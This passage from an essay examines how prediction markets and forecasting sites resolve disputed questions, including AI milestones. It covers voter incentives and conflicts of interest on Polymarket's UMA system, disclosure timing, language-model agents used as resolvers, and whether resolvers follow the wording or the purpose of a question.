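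The penalty rewards agreement, though, and agreement and truth can come apart. Take a voter who knows the true answer but will collect $W$ if the false one wins. Let $L$ be the penalty for ending up in the minority, $\pi$ the chance that the false answer wins if she votes honestly, and $\delta$ the amount by which her vote raises that chance if she doesn't. Leaving aside any fall in the value of her tokens, a dishonest vote pays when

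$$\delta W > (1 - 2\pi - \delta)\,L$$

With $50,000 to win, a $1,000 penalty and a 20% chance that the false answer wins anyway, she profits from lying if her vote raises that chance by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Only a large holder can do that. Once $\pi$ exceeds one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a voter with no bet does better by voting for the false answer.

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal matched a year of voting records with Polymarket accounts and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to accounts on the site. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. The ten largest UMA holders cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

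Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, and that UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision maker. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, said that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter, who goes by "Scout," admitted to betting on the disputes he voted on and defended the practice, saying that voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. A group that pools UMA votes had already dismissed him from its voting committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denies.

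The newspaper's figures count conflicts of interest. They don't show how many rulings were wrong, because a conflicted voter may still vote correctly. But Polymarket's 0.2% is beside the point, because the judge's quality matters precisely in the disputed contracts. Astral Codex Ten reviewed several notorious disputes and found one real breakdown, over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders who held Yes pushed the vote their way while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. With two minutes left, an employee said the answer was No. When it was clear the voters had no time to switch, Polymarket changed its own opinion to Yes.

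Few of these disputes are about AI. Others concern ceasefires, a livestreamer's announcement and whether the Ukrainian president wore a suit. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that one of the largest, on a contract with $345 million in trading, was about whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace. Voters have little to argue about when a market settles on an AI leaderboard at a fixed hour, but the same people would decide a Polymarket contract on whether a company had "achieved AGI", which would be much easier to dispute.

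### Achieved by the deadline, or known by it?

One dispute applies to AI almost unchanged. A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds a vast amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June.

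Nobody disputed that the sale had happened in time, but Polymarket ruled that it didn't count because no statement, transaction record or credible report had confirmed it before the deadline. After challenges, the ruling went to a UMA vote, and the price of a Yes share fell below one cent. According to *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026), Polymarket added the note about confirmation only after the argument had begun. Traders had reason to be angry. Either reading would have been fair if the contract had included it from the start.

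For AI, the gap between the event and the news can be much longer than a day, because a laboratory may have a model for months before announcing it. A trader on Manifold pointed out that a company might keep an Olympiad-winning system secret for longer if people saw it as a step towards powerful general AI. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely in any month of the year and the developer waits three months to announce it. A quarter of that year's breakthroughs will then become public after 31 December. If the criterion is "publicly known by 31 December", a forecaster who correctly predicted a breakthrough that year will lose in those cases.

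The Metaculus question on weakly general AI resolves to the date of the first public description of the system, so the answer depends on when a company chose to disclose it. Asking whether the capability was "achieved by" a deadline comes closer to measuring the capability itself, but the resolver has to trust the company's account of what it had and when. A company that wants to look ahead of its rivals has a motive to backdate its claim. A workable compromise is to require achievement by the deadline but accept evidence for some months afterwards, provided the evidence includes something the company couldn't easily have produced later, such as answers it deposited with an outsider at the time.

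### Language models as resolvers

Language models are cheap to use as judges, and they have no bets on the outcome. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents resolve 1,499 forecasting questions by searching the web. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on every question, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, one person would need about 325 hours to resolve the full set.

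The agents got four of the 100 questions wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. In two of the errors, the agents answered Yes instead of No or the reverse. In the other two, they answered questions that should have been annulled because the required data didn't exist. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling, and the agents caught one. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

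That is a worrying weakness for this task. The questions were also easy by design, because the researchers kept only those that another agent considered almost certain to be resolvable automatically, and none of the 12 topics was AI. The error rate is probably higher on contested questions about AI capabilities, where the difficulty is often noticing that the criteria have stopped making sense. Running more copies of the model would help only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

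Metaculus (2023) asked its users when AI would resolve the site's Yes-or-No questions. It hadn't happened by 2025, and forecasters put the chance by 2030 at 71%. In the meantime, it would be sensible to let models propose answers and have a person check any that somebody disputes. Questions about AI also pose a problem that no other subject does, because a model might have to judge its own developer's claim, such as whether Google's model came first.

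### The letter of the criteria and their purpose

Whoever rules has to decide what to do when a question's wording conflicts with its aim. Questions about the 2025 Olympiad show how widely the two can differ. Manifold resolved its market on the Yudkowsky–Christiano bet to Yes and its question about a publicly accessible model to No. Polymarket named two contests for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, as its sources. The last trades listed by Struct, a site that displays market data, priced a Yes share there at a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* likewise relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets for its verdict.

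The Grand Challenge required the AI's code to be public before the contest began. Yudkowsky had warned that this "foolish little real-world obstacle" could make a true claim about the technology resolve as false. The requirement is useful because it lets outsiders run the system and check that nobody helped it. But a reader who concluded from Polymarket's price that AI had failed at the Olympiad would have been badly misled.

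The best argument for ruling by the letter of the question is that its wording is the only thing all the forecasters saw. They chose their probabilities by reading it, and some did well because they read it carefully. A resolver who then rules by the question's purpose takes credit from those forecasters and gives it to people who skimmed the title. Ruling by the letter also limits the harm a biased resolver can do. If the text says a named source decides, a resolver with a bet on the outcome has little room to cheat, whereas almost any ruling can be defended as following the "spirit" of a question.

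A forecaster who can't tell which approach the resolver will take also has to forecast how the resolver will rule. In the example from the start, she gave a 41.5% chance that the criterion would be met and a 30% chance that the capability would be achieved. If she thinks the resolver is equally likely to follow the wording or to rule correctly on the capability, her best answer is about 36%, the average of the two, which no longer states her probability for either one.

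The best argument for ruling by a question's purpose is that written criteria can't cover everything, and people with something to gain will look for the gaps. Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled using maps from a respected research institute. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the contract Yes, the advance vanished from the map, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. Following the letter of the contract meant paying out on a forgery. An AI developer that trains on a leaked answer key makes a benchmark score similarly misleading, and a resolver who may look only at the published score has to accept it.

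Ruling by purpose is harder when people disagree about what the purpose was. Suppose that in 2029 the judges identify Kurzweil's machine because it is obviously cleverer than a person. Some people think Kapor would break the spirit of the bet by claiming victory on that basis. A commenter on Manifold replied that Kapor had always argued that it is hard to imitate a human exactly, so such a win would be entirely within the spirit of the bet.

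For most milestone forecasts, the wording of the criteria should decide whenever it gives a clear answer and the evidence is genuine. The criteria should explicitly make an exception for forged or contaminated evidence. When the wording doesn't give a clear answer, the purpose of the question is the better guide, especially if the resolver has explained it beforehand, as Christiano did. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules include a safeguard against using purpose as an excuse. They allow changes that bring the test closer to Turing's intent, but both men must agree as long as both are available.
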